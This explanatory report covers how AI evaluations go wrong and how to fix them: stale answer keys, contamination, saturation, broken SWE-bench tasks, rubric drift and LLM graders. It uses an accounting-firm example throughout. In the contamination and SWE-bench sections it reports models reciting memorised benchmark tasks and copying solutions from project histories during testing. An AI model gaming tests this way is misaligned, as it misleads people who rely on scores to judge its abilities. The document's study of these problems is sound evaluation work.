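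BoolQ also supplies a passage of text with each question, and those passages have aged too. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Temporal Alignment Gap fell from +2.7 points without the passages to −12.2 points with them, apparently because the model reverted to old answers when it read them. An assistant that searches a library of outdated tax guides could give outdated answers for the same reason.

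### How an old answer key can reverse a ranking

Suppose a year later the law has changed the answers to 36 of the firm's 120 time-sensitive items, and nobody has updated the answer key. The firm uses the test to choose between two models. They do equally well on all the other items, but on these 36, model A mostly answers according to the new law and model B mostly according to the old one.

| | Model A | Model B |
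|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 280 stable items | 252 | 252 |
| Right answers on the 84 unchanged time-sensitive items | 76 | 76 |
| Current answers on the 36 changed items | 24 | 2 |
| Old answers on the 36 changed items | 8 | 32 |
| **Score with the old key** | **336/400 = 84%** | **360/400 = 90%** |
| **Score with the corrected key** | **352/400 = 88%** | **330/400 = 82.5%** |

With the old key, the firm would choose B by six points. With the corrected key, A wins by five and a half.

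The Dataset Drift Score here is 36/120, or 30%, whichever model the firm tests. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is 20% for A and under 2% for B, because the old key marks 24 of A's up-to-date answers wrong but only 2 of B's. The Temporal Alignment Gap is +13.3 points for A and −25 points for B. Time-sensitive items make up 30% of the test, so multiplying each gap by 0.3 gives the change in the overall score, which is +4 points for A and −7.5 points for B.

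If the firm has kept the old answers, it can also see why B does badly. B gives the old answer on 32 of the 36 changed items, so its problem is outdated knowledge, and up-to-date reference documents might fix it. A model that gave 32 wrong answers with no such pattern would need a different remedy.

Faulty items do not always reverse a ranking. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied coding tests that require details missing from the instructions, such as the exact name of a constant. In one test, 25 of 98 graded stages depended on a name or file path that a model could not have inferred. Parts of the software that depended on such a detail failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable parts that did not. The ranking of models still held up when Ding removed the affected tests.

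If every model fails an item, each loses the same point and their ranking doesn't change. A wrong label changes the ranking only if some models match it more often than others. This is likely when the label reflects a law that has since changed and the firm is comparing an older model with a newer one, which is a common reason for running the test.

### Contamination

The firm's private questions can leak when staff paste them into other tools, and each test run on a vendor's model sends the vendor all 400. The firm can check for leaks by giving a model the first half of a question and asking for the rest, or by asking the model for details the firm removed when editing the question.

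OpenAI ran a more elaborate check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported fault in open-source software. It used GPT-5 to prompt three other models over 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorised. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and the exact fix when shown only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a snippet of the task description.

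OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. The probes are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 they had memorised or how much this raised their scores. An organisation could conclude less from probes that found no memorisation, because a model can benefit from having seen an item without being able to recite it.

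A model's reasoning may also suggest that it saw a test item in training. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced that setting. An organisation with dated items can also compare scores on items written before and after the model's training cutoff, as Yan and colleagues do with LiveMedBench.

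Answers can also leak during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped a related test, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes preventing this on the test of the same name by removing the later history and cutting off network access. The accounting firm can prevent a similar leak by keeping its answer key out of any folder that the assistant can search.

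### Saturation

A test can become saturated even when its labels are correct. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of sixty tests were saturated. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a test by the standard error of that gap to get R, then calculate a saturation index, exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and they count a test as saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher.

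The index depends heavily on how uncertainty is calculated. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 400 items and the fifth-best scores 90%. The ordinary standard error of the difference is about 2 points, which gives an index of 0.38, or "moderate". But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating the results. The 400 items then count as 20, so the standard error rises to 9 points and the index rises to 0.95, or "very high".

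When they used the full number of items instead, only 18% of the sixty tests stayed in the same band out of five, although the tests' order remained similar. Their index is therefore better for ranking tests than for counting the saturated ones. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated also follows partly from the formula, which includes the number of items.

Akhtar and colleagues also warn that keeping test items private does not prevent saturation. Only four of their sixty tests were private, so the evidence is thin, but the claim makes sense. Secrecy keeps models from memorising the answers, but a model that has become good at the work will still get them right.

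Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, combine saturation with two other properties. They collected scores on 158 tests from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index is a weighted average of three components, each with a weight of about a third:

- **Discrimination** combines the share of pairs of models whose scores differ by more than a small margin with the spread of the middle 80% of scores.
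- **Anti-saturation** is the room left above current scores, with more weight on the scores of strong models and a small adjustment for the recent rate of improvement.
- **Impact** is how widely developers report the test, with reports on strong models counting for more.

| Test | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
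| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| MMLU (multiple choice in many subjects) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Zhu and colleagues checked the index on two groups of tests chosen beforehand. The seven widely regarded as saturated averaged 0.225, and the five still in active use at the frontier averaged 0.605. This gap is encouraging, but the index's impact component favours tests in active use by design. Sparse data can also distort the index. HumanEval, an old coding test, gets a higher discrimination score than MMLU-Pro, but results on it were reported for only four of the models.

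The index doesn't measure whether a test's labels are correct or whether its items resemble anyone's work, so a high value isn't a reason to adopt the test. Impact also has no meaning for a private test. The accounting firm can still use the other two ideas. It can record how far apart its candidates score and how far the best score is from the maximum, and it can add harder questions when that second gap is small.

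### Items that no longer resemble the work

To see whether the test still matches what staff ask, the firm can draw 400 recent queries at random, sort them into the test's topics and compare the shares. Suppose questions about home offices make up 12% of the test but only 4% of recent queries. Another 6% of recent queries concern the new deduction for people aged 65 and over, which the test doesn't cover. The firm can correct for the excess of home-office questions by scoring each topic separately and weighting each score by the topic's share of recent queries. Reweighting can't account for the new deduction, because the test has no questions about it.

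A test's topics may match those of real requests even when its wording does not. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* criticises older coding tests for giving far more detail than a developer would give a colleague. Its example, an instruction from SWE-Bench Pro, has 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols. Snorkel AI is promoting its own test, which uses shorter requests, but the difference in detail is easy to see.

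Specialists can label logged queries more reliably once they have been edited into clear, complete questions, but the assistant will mostly receive vague ones. The firm can keep the original wording beside each edited version and test the assistant on both for a sample of items. If the assistant does much worse on the originals, the main score overstates how well it will do in everyday use.

Software can help write the missing items. *YourBench* (2025) generates questions from an organisation's current documents. Human raters judged about 85% of the questions valid, so experts would still have to reject roughly one in seven.

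### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had a more thorough labelling procedure than most organisations could afford. OpenAI began with 1,699 tasks from an earlier collection, had three experts review each one independently, and released the best 500 in August 2024. Epoch AI says 93 developers were involved, and estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other model developers to do the same.

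Progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working fix with another name fails.
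- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. One task describes a single fault, but its tests cover three faults that the original programmers had fixed together.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole test. Even if the 362 tasks it did not choose were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate. A model that failed every faulty task could then score at most about 84%, and the best score was already close to that. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including the one with the `edit_only` setting, so some of the latest gains may have come from memorized answers.

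An audit of failures can't find tests that are too easy to pass. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for such tests by asking four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed. The maintainers judged many of these fixes not good enough to accept into the software. The test's scores were therefore too low for some purposes and too high for others, and correcting the faulty tests would not by itself have made the scores a good guide to acceptable code.

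OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, making their own judgement before seeing the software's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks (34% of the public tasks). A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 (27%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

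By then the best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks were broken and the best model failed about 20% of all tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers named such weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so other people can't simply remove the broken tasks and rescore their models. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with audit results, the tests' hidden requirements, leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The accounting firm can do this for its own test with the records it already keeps. It can report that model A scored 84% with the old key and 88% with the corrected one, and list the 36 labels that changed.

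## Writing criteria and revising them

A specialist corrects an answer key by looking up the current law. A rubric is harder to check because no handbook lists everything a good answer should contain. People largely work that out by reading answers, and they may revise their criteria as they read.

### From sample outputs to a score

Suppose the accounting firm also wants to grade the short memos that its assistant drafts for clients. Two good memos may not share a single sentence, so one reference memo would be a poor standard. The firm starts by collecting about fifty memos, preferably from several models so that it sees more than one kind of mistake. A specialist reads each memo and notes in ordinary words what makes it usable or unusable, such as "right deduction, wrong year". The firm then turns recurring notes into criteria.

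A grader has to be able to answer yes or no to each criterion from the memo. "Gives the standard deduction for the year the client asked about" meets this requirement, but "The memo is accurate" doesn't, because a memo can be right about nine things and wrong about a tenth. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of 1,346 tasks from law, finance, medicine and other fields, applies similar rules. Each checkpoint covers one requirement, is either true or false, and specifies content the response must include. Most tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints, which experts weight from 1 to 10. At least one other expert in the field then reviews the list.

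Errors that could do harm get negative points. As in the insulin example, the score is the points for all criteria met, penalties included, divided by the total positive points. The firm then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the rubric and one memo look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the memo meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right conclusion about the deduction | +10 | Yes |
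| Cites the provision that supports the conclusion | +6 | No |
| Tells the client which records to keep | +4 | Yes |
| Relies on a rule that is no longer in force | −8 | Yes |

The memo earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 positive points, so it scores 6/20 = 0.30. Without the outdated rule it would have scored 0.70.

Clipping matters when a memo's penalties exceed the points it earns. A memo that met only the third criterion and incurred the penalty would score −4/20, or −0.20, which clipping raises to 0. The firm has to decide whether to clip each memo's score or only the average. Inspect Evals' version of HealthBench lets single answers score below zero and clips only the average. For one perfect memo and one at −0.20, that method gives an average of 0.40, whereas clipping each memo first gives 0.50. Clipping only the average is better if the firm wants a harmful memo to lower the average more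 than a useless one does.

Finally, two specialists separately apply the rubric to memos that were not used to write it. If they often disagree about whether a memo meets a criterion, the criterion's wording is probably unclear.

### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench is a large-scale example of this work, involving 262 physicians from 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* gives a total of 48,562 distinct criteria, nearly ten for each of the 5,000 conversations. The conversations are realistic but did not come from patients' logs. OpenAI generated some artificially and got others from people trying to make models fail.

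According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and only 8% clear communication. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%, against 49% for the models of April 2025. The physicians' advice is unlikely to be that much worse. The gap may be partly due to them writing less, since a longer reply has more chances to meet the completeness criteria.

HealthBench Professional, a later test of more clinical tasks, corrects for this. It takes off 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a reply of 4,000 characters loses almost six points. In July 2026, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* listed three models with adjusted scores from 55.7 to 60.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first. An adjustment for length can also raise a score. LLM Reference lists a model whose score on the original HealthBench rose from 55.6 to 57.0 after adjustment,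 with replies averaging 1,764 characters.

The accounting firm could use a similar correction if its staff want short memos. A flat penalty for length is crude, though, because it treats a necessary warning the same as a repeated sentence. Penalizing repetition would be fairer, but a grader would have to judge what counts as repetition.

HealthBench also illustrates a trade-off between using criteria that physicians agree on and distinguishing between models. Its Consensus subset uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. In a chart of results from OpenAI, GPT-4o scores 32.0 and GPT-5-thinking 67.2 on the full test, a gap of 35 points. On the Consensus subset they score 88.7 and 95.7, a gap of 7 points. Even the older model met most of the criteria that physicians most agree on. The smaller gap still matters, because the share of points missed fell from 11.3% to 4.3%.

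### How criteria changed in the EvalGen study

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people develop criteria while grading. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 proposes criteria from the developer's instructions to the model, and the developer edits them. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM grader, while the developer marks outputs good or bad. EvalGen picks the version of each check that best matches those marks.

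Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool. Shankar and colleagues gave them 100 tweets and GPT-3.5's outputs for each. The model had to name up to three well-known people or other entities in each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks. Two graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this useful. One of the others said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

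Shankar and colleagues observed what they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. The drift took two forms, and the same five participants showed both.

The first was adding criteria. When participants met a new kind of bad output, they wanted a new check for it.

Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output containing an entity that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Others had to work out what they meant by "no hashtags". If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen generated the same code for both, which looked for the "#" character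 and so did only what the second participant wanted.

Graders whose criteria change partway through can feel bound by their earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Others went back and changed theirs. The accounting firm's specialists should also regrade their first memos at the end of a session, or those grades will reflect criteria they have since dropped.

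The participants were divided on whether the checks matched their grades. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8.

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that writes criteria and checks without asking anyone about the criteria. They used two other tasks: extracting medical details from 84 doctor-patient calls without revealing identities, and writing descriptions of 100 products. Two of the researchers graded every output. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they reject.

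| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

On the product task, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs and SPADE about 24, but EvalGen also rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. On the medical task, EvalGen needed fewer checks than SPADE but caught no more bad outputs, and both missed two-thirds of them.

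The comparison is weak evidence that human involvement helps. The researchers supplied EvalGen's criteria themselves, and people who both write the criteria and grade the outputs will tend to grade in line with those criteria. The two systems also choose among checks in different ways, so the criteria may not account for the whole gain. However, EvalGen had only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had all of them.

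The user study was also limited, because its nine developers spent less than an hour on a task that was not their own, and none of them put the checks into use. It shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or whether it stops. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it stops, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. They compare graders to courts, which keep refining standards as new cases arrive. But their participants had little time to settle on criteria and no professional standard to start from. A tax specialist who already knows what a memo must contain might change their criteria less.

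### Learning from the outputs or overfitting to them

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help with their diet or with mathematics. Each person wrote criteria for three requests in one of the two fields, then read three models' answers to each request and revised the criteria. Five language models did the same.

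Experts, lay users and models wrote different criteria. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein, while a lay user wanted a list of every ingredient. Lay users generally cared more about cost, plain language and layout. The models mostly turned the request into criteria, for example that advice on Crohn's disease should suit a 25-year-old woman with the condition.

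The experts did much of their specialist work before seeing any outputs. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the outputs, but averaged 4.2 such criteria afterwards. Their average number of criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The outputs may have drawn their attention to wording and away from what a dietitian would ask a client.

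Some of the later criteria were clearly improvements. For example, a dietitian added a criterion against the paleo diet and carb cycling after one answer about weight loss recommended both. The models made no such corrections, and their criteria sometimes contradicted the experts'. One model's criterion required an explanation of the glycemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted answers to avoid.

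Other criteria looked more like descriptions of the answers. After reading an output that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say so right away. That may be good advice, but all three groups began to write criteria about features of the outputs they were reading. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the change is genuine drift and how much is overfitting, where criteria suit the outputs people happened to read but would work less well on others.

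Their study can't settle this, because they never used the criteria to score new outputs, but the examples suggest a way to tell the two apart. A dietitian who had thought of the paleo diet beforehand would have ruled it out then. The participants in the EvalGen study would have been much less likely to start by asking for "most" entities to be proper nouns. They relaxed the requirement after seeing outputs that did not meet it. A specialist who has not read the outputs can therefore help by saying whether the task requires the new criterion.

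Szymanski and colleagues propose an order of work in which experts write criteria before seeing outputs and, if there is money, return afterwards to look for errors and omissions. Lay users would contribute while testing the product. Models would draft basic checks from the request alone, so that they cannot copy the faults of an answer. No one has tried this order in practice, and their study was small. The models also worked from short instructions in 2024, so current models with better instructions might write less generic criteria.

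### Finding faulty and missing criteria

Reading a rubric on its own does not expose most of its faults. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta et al., 2026) illustrates this with a request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that no other sheet has changed. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers. Both get full marks, although only the formulas will update when someone edits the data. A third attempt restyles a heading on another sheet, and it is unclear from the rubric whether that counts as a change.

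The same approach works for the accounting firm's memos:

| Fault | Example in the memo rubric | How the firm can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | Demands a figure that the client never supplied | Memos that specialists accept fail the criterion |
| Incomplete | Has nothing about filing deadlines | Two memos get the same score, but specialists clearly prefer one |
| Uncheckable | "Shows sound judgment" | The verdict changes when someone grades the same memo again |
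| Bundled | "Cites the rule and explains it simply" | Graders disagree about memos that do only half |
| Badly weighted | Gives layout 8 points and the conclusion 3 | A memo with the wrong conclusion still scores well |

The firm shouldn't delete a criterion just because every memo meets it. "Does not reveal another client's details" belongs in the rubric even if no memo has ever failed it.

Hasanbeig and colleagues automated the search with RubricCraft, which has models attempt a task, grades the attempts, looks for faults like these, and rewrites the rubric. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, its rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model had written from the task and the original workbook.

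Most of that improvement was already in RubricCraft's first drafts. In a further comparison on one model's outputs, the first drafts passed 32.7% of the wrong outputs and the revised rubrics passed 32.1%. The drafts were better than the plain rubrics, probably because RubricCraft had more detailed instructions and access to the differences between the reference solution and the original workbook, while the plain rubrics were written without either.

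After attempts from three different models revealed faults that a single attempt had not, RubricCraft revised 20 rubrics it had previously accepted. AI reviewers audited 19 of these revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 worse. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. But the revised rubrics passed 40.6% of the wrong outputs in the further comparison. Some of those outputs counted as wrong only because the reference was faulty. In other cases, RubricCraft had changed the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models made, which is the kind of overfitting that Szymanski and colleagues worry about.

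An organisation may already have a record of its experts' criteria in the comments they leave on drafts. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a rubric from such comments. The model used the rubric to predict what a reviewer would write about a marked passage, compared its prediction with the real comment, and revised the rubric over ten rounds. The researchers used 60% of the documents for this, 20% to choose the best version of the rubric and 20% for the final test.

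An LLM grader scored the predicted comments from 0 to 10. The average across nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one, so most of the improvement again came from the first draft. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. One new criterion penalized literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

The result is less impressive on comments that people wrote. Seven of the nine tasks used artificial comments that a model had derived from existing rubrics, which makes it easier to recover a rubric from them. On the two tasks with real comments, the final rubric raised the score from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. Partners' comments on old memos would still be an easy place for the accounting firm to start, although they would not cover mistakes that no partner noticed.

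The weights given to criteria should be checked separately from the criteria themselves. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 rubrics written by human experts. They had a language model play a panel of five specialists and judge which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that they could score this way, the criteria the panel judged less essential tended to have larger weights. These are disagreements between human experts and a model, and the experts may sometimes have been right.

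Another of their results depends less on exact rankings. They calculated how much of the full score an answer could keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. The worst case for each rubric, averaged across rubrics, was 95%. The score stays high because the rubrics have many criteria, and one of twenty equal criteria is worth only 5%. If a wrong conclusion makes a memo useless, the firm should fail the memo regardless of its other points.

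### Legal answers with more than one defensible solution

Legal work is particularly hard to assess with a rubric because good lawyers can reach different conclusions, and they also grade differently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, describes 15 German practice exams, each graded by 15 or 16 markers who had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale.

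Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between LLM and human graders more than any other factor. However, the underlying studies measure agreement against different standards and rarely report how well the human graders agreed with each other. The finding also does not show that experts should write the rubrics instead of models, since models can write task-specific rubrics too.

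For each task in *Xpertbench*, including 215 in law, a model drafts the rubric from the request and an expert's reference answer, and an expert then revises it. This means the expert doesn't have to write the rubric from scratch. But a draft based on one answer may present that answer's approach as the only correct one, and an expert who reads the draft first may not think of others. The experts could avoid this by listing the acceptable approaches before reading the draft.

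German examination law has two rules that would improve many professional rubrics. Examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, and they must not count the same error twice. Suppose a tax memo wrongly treats a repair as an improvement to a building, then correctly works out how to spread the cost over several years. Under a rubric written for an immediate deduction, the memo would lose points for the classification and again for every later step. Under a fairer rubric, it would lose points for the classification, and graders would check whether the later steps follow from it. If a question has two defensible treatments, the rubric needs a set of criteria for each, and graders should send any third treatment to a specialist.

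Nagl reports that nobody has tested how automatic graders handle alternative solutions or errors that follow from earlier errors. A firm that wants to rely on an LLM grader for legal or tax work should therefore check the grader on memos that contain each of these.

### Revising criteria without fitting them to the system

Criteria written after someone has read a system's outputs may favour that system, so a better score may only mean an easier test. This is the argument for fixing criteria in advance, and the relaxed rule on proper nouns and the rubrics that came to accept a shared mistake are evidence for it. They are a reason to control how criteria are revised, but fixing the criteria before anyone saw an output would have left out the dietitian's warning about the paleo diet.

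The firm can begin by freezing each version of the rubric and keeping a record of the versions, as it does with its answer key. When it compares memos, it grades them all with the same version, because scores from two versions are not directly comparable, even if the firm has changed only one criterion. Hasanbeig and colleagues also store a digital fingerprint of each accepted rubric, so that anyone can detect a later change.

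It then confirms the new version on memos that played no part in the revision. Suppose the specialists used 60 memos to revise the rubric and set another 60 aside. They also judged all 120 memos acceptable or unacceptable without using the rubric, and the firm counts how often each version gives the same verdict:

| | Version 1 agrees with specialists | Version 2 agrees with specialists |
|---|---|---|
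| 60 memos used in the revision | 46 | 56 |
| 60 memos set aside | 45 | 49 |

The number of correct verdicts rose by ten on the memos that the specialists had studied but by only four on the others, so more than half of the apparent improvement did not carry over. Even the gain of four might be luck. If version 2 corrected seven verdicts and spoiled three, two equally good rubrics would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The firm would need more memos to be confident that version 2 is better. It would also need a new set after any further revision that draws on these 60, because they would no longer be unseen.

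Agreement with specialists is the right measure of a revised rubric because the memos' scores alone can't show whether the revision improved it. If scores rise, the rubric may have stopped penalising good memos or started passing bad ones.

Memos set aside from the same assistant have a weakness, because they share its habits. If it never mentions filing deadlines, and the specialists have stopped expecting it to, they will accept the new memos as readily as the old ones. Some of the memos should therefore come from other models or from the firm's own staff. A specialist who has read none of the memos should also review each change, with the reason for it in writing:

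| Proposed change | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add "relies only on rules in force" | Six memos relied on a repealed rule | Accept: the firm would always have required this |
| Require a citation for each conclusion instead of each sentence | The firm's best human memos fail the old criterion | Accept: the old criterion was unfair |
| Require answers to most of the client's questions instead of all | The assistant often misses one | Reject: only the assistant's failures support it |

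## Grading at scale and correcting the grader

Suppose the firm settles on a rubric and starts grading memos as the assistant drafts them, 2,200 a month. At ten minutes per memo, a specialist would need 367 hours a month to grade them all, more than two full-time jobs. Software can check that a cited provision exists, but not that it supports the conclusion. So the firm must either grade a sample or have an LLM grader read everything.

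A sample is enough to estimate the overall share of memos that are acceptable. A specialist can judge 200 memos in about 33 hours, and if 80% are acceptable, the estimate is accurate to within five or six percentage points. But 200 memos on twenty topics leave only ten per topic, and a sample can't identify the bad memos among the other 2,000. Continuous evaluation usually relies on an LLM grader because organisations want results for each topic and each memo.

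### How closely LLM graders match experts

The broadest evidence comes from medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Some of the studies compared LLM graders with experts:

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that match | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
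| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

These medians may overstate how well graders perform, since researchers whose grader did badly have less reason to publish the comparison. They also depend on which experts count as the standard. One grader in the review matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. On the other hand, the most common grader was GPT-4o, which is now old, and current models may do better.

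According to Nagl, HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. This comparison covered only the 34 criteria in the Consensus subset, so it is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation, such as whether a reply responds to a patient's fear of needles.

Nagl describes a test of legal research with yes-or-no criteria written by attorneys. LLM graders from three providers reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached only 0.64 with each other. A majority is a more reliable standard than one person, so these figures don't show that the models grade better than attorneys. If every attorney and the LLM grader were each right 85% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, two attorneys would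 agree on 74.5% of items. The grader would agree with the majority of three attorneys on about 81%, despite being no more accurate than any one of them.

### Criteria that LLM graders judge well and badly

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| What the grader had to judge | How it compared with experts |
|---|---|
| Whether a patient's records support each statement in an account of a hospital stay | 89% agreement over 13,290 statements |
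| German public-law exam answers, with a grading scheme and a sample solution | Weighted kappa of 0.91 |
| The same exam answers with neither | Weighted kappa of 0.58 |
| Replies in mental-health counselling | 73% agreement |
| Medical concepts in their original form | Kappa of 0.78 |
| Medical concepts that researchers had altered | Kappa of 0.24 |

The first row and the last three come from Li and colleagues' review, and the exam results from Nagl's. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The rows use different measures, so they don't form a ranking, but LLM graders seem to do best when given a specific thing to look for and a source to compare it with. Nagl also reports that, without a reference answer, these graders agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. If Congress has changed a deduction and the firm's grader doesn't have the new figure, it will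 probably pass a memo that uses the old one, so the firm should give the grader the current rule along with the criterion.

Providing the grading scheme and sample solution improved GPT-5's agreement with the law examiners but lowered GPT-5.1's, so the firm has to test whether this guidance helps the particular model it uses.

LLM graders are less reliable when they judge a whole text at once. Li and colleagues found that these graders may reward fluent writing despite factual errors, or mistake clear organisation for completeness. In one study of clinical summaries, graders were poor at detecting repetition and invented facts. The grader in the table reached 89% agreement, but it checked the summary one statement at a time against the patient's records.

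Adding up points can also hide a fatal error. Nagl describes three model-written judgments from a Polish exam for the public-procurement appeals board. An LLM grader given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored them 85 to 90 out of 100. The examining committee had scored them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

LLM graders also handle unusual but defensible views poorly. In a Thai bar-exam study, the grading rules left some questions open, and three examiners disagreed. Of 26 LLM graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. A tax firm would probably see similar trouble when LLMs grade memos that take an uncommon but legitimate position.

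Some professional judgments cannot be checked against a source. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick, from two AI safety research proposals, the one that experienced researchers prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test keeps only the 92 pairs whose labels the researchers were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

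With only 92 pairs, the 95% range around that 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. More time might improve both scores, but large-scale grading also tends to allow little time per item.

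### Correcting the raw pass rate

The firm will have to live with an imperfect grader, but it can correct for the grader's average errors. Suppose the grader passes 90% of the memos that specialists would accept, so its sensitivity, q1, is 0.9. It fails 70% of those that they would reject, so its specificity, q0, is 0.7. If 80% of memos are acceptable, the results for every 1,000 memos look like this:

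| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable memos** | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| **Unacceptable memos** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
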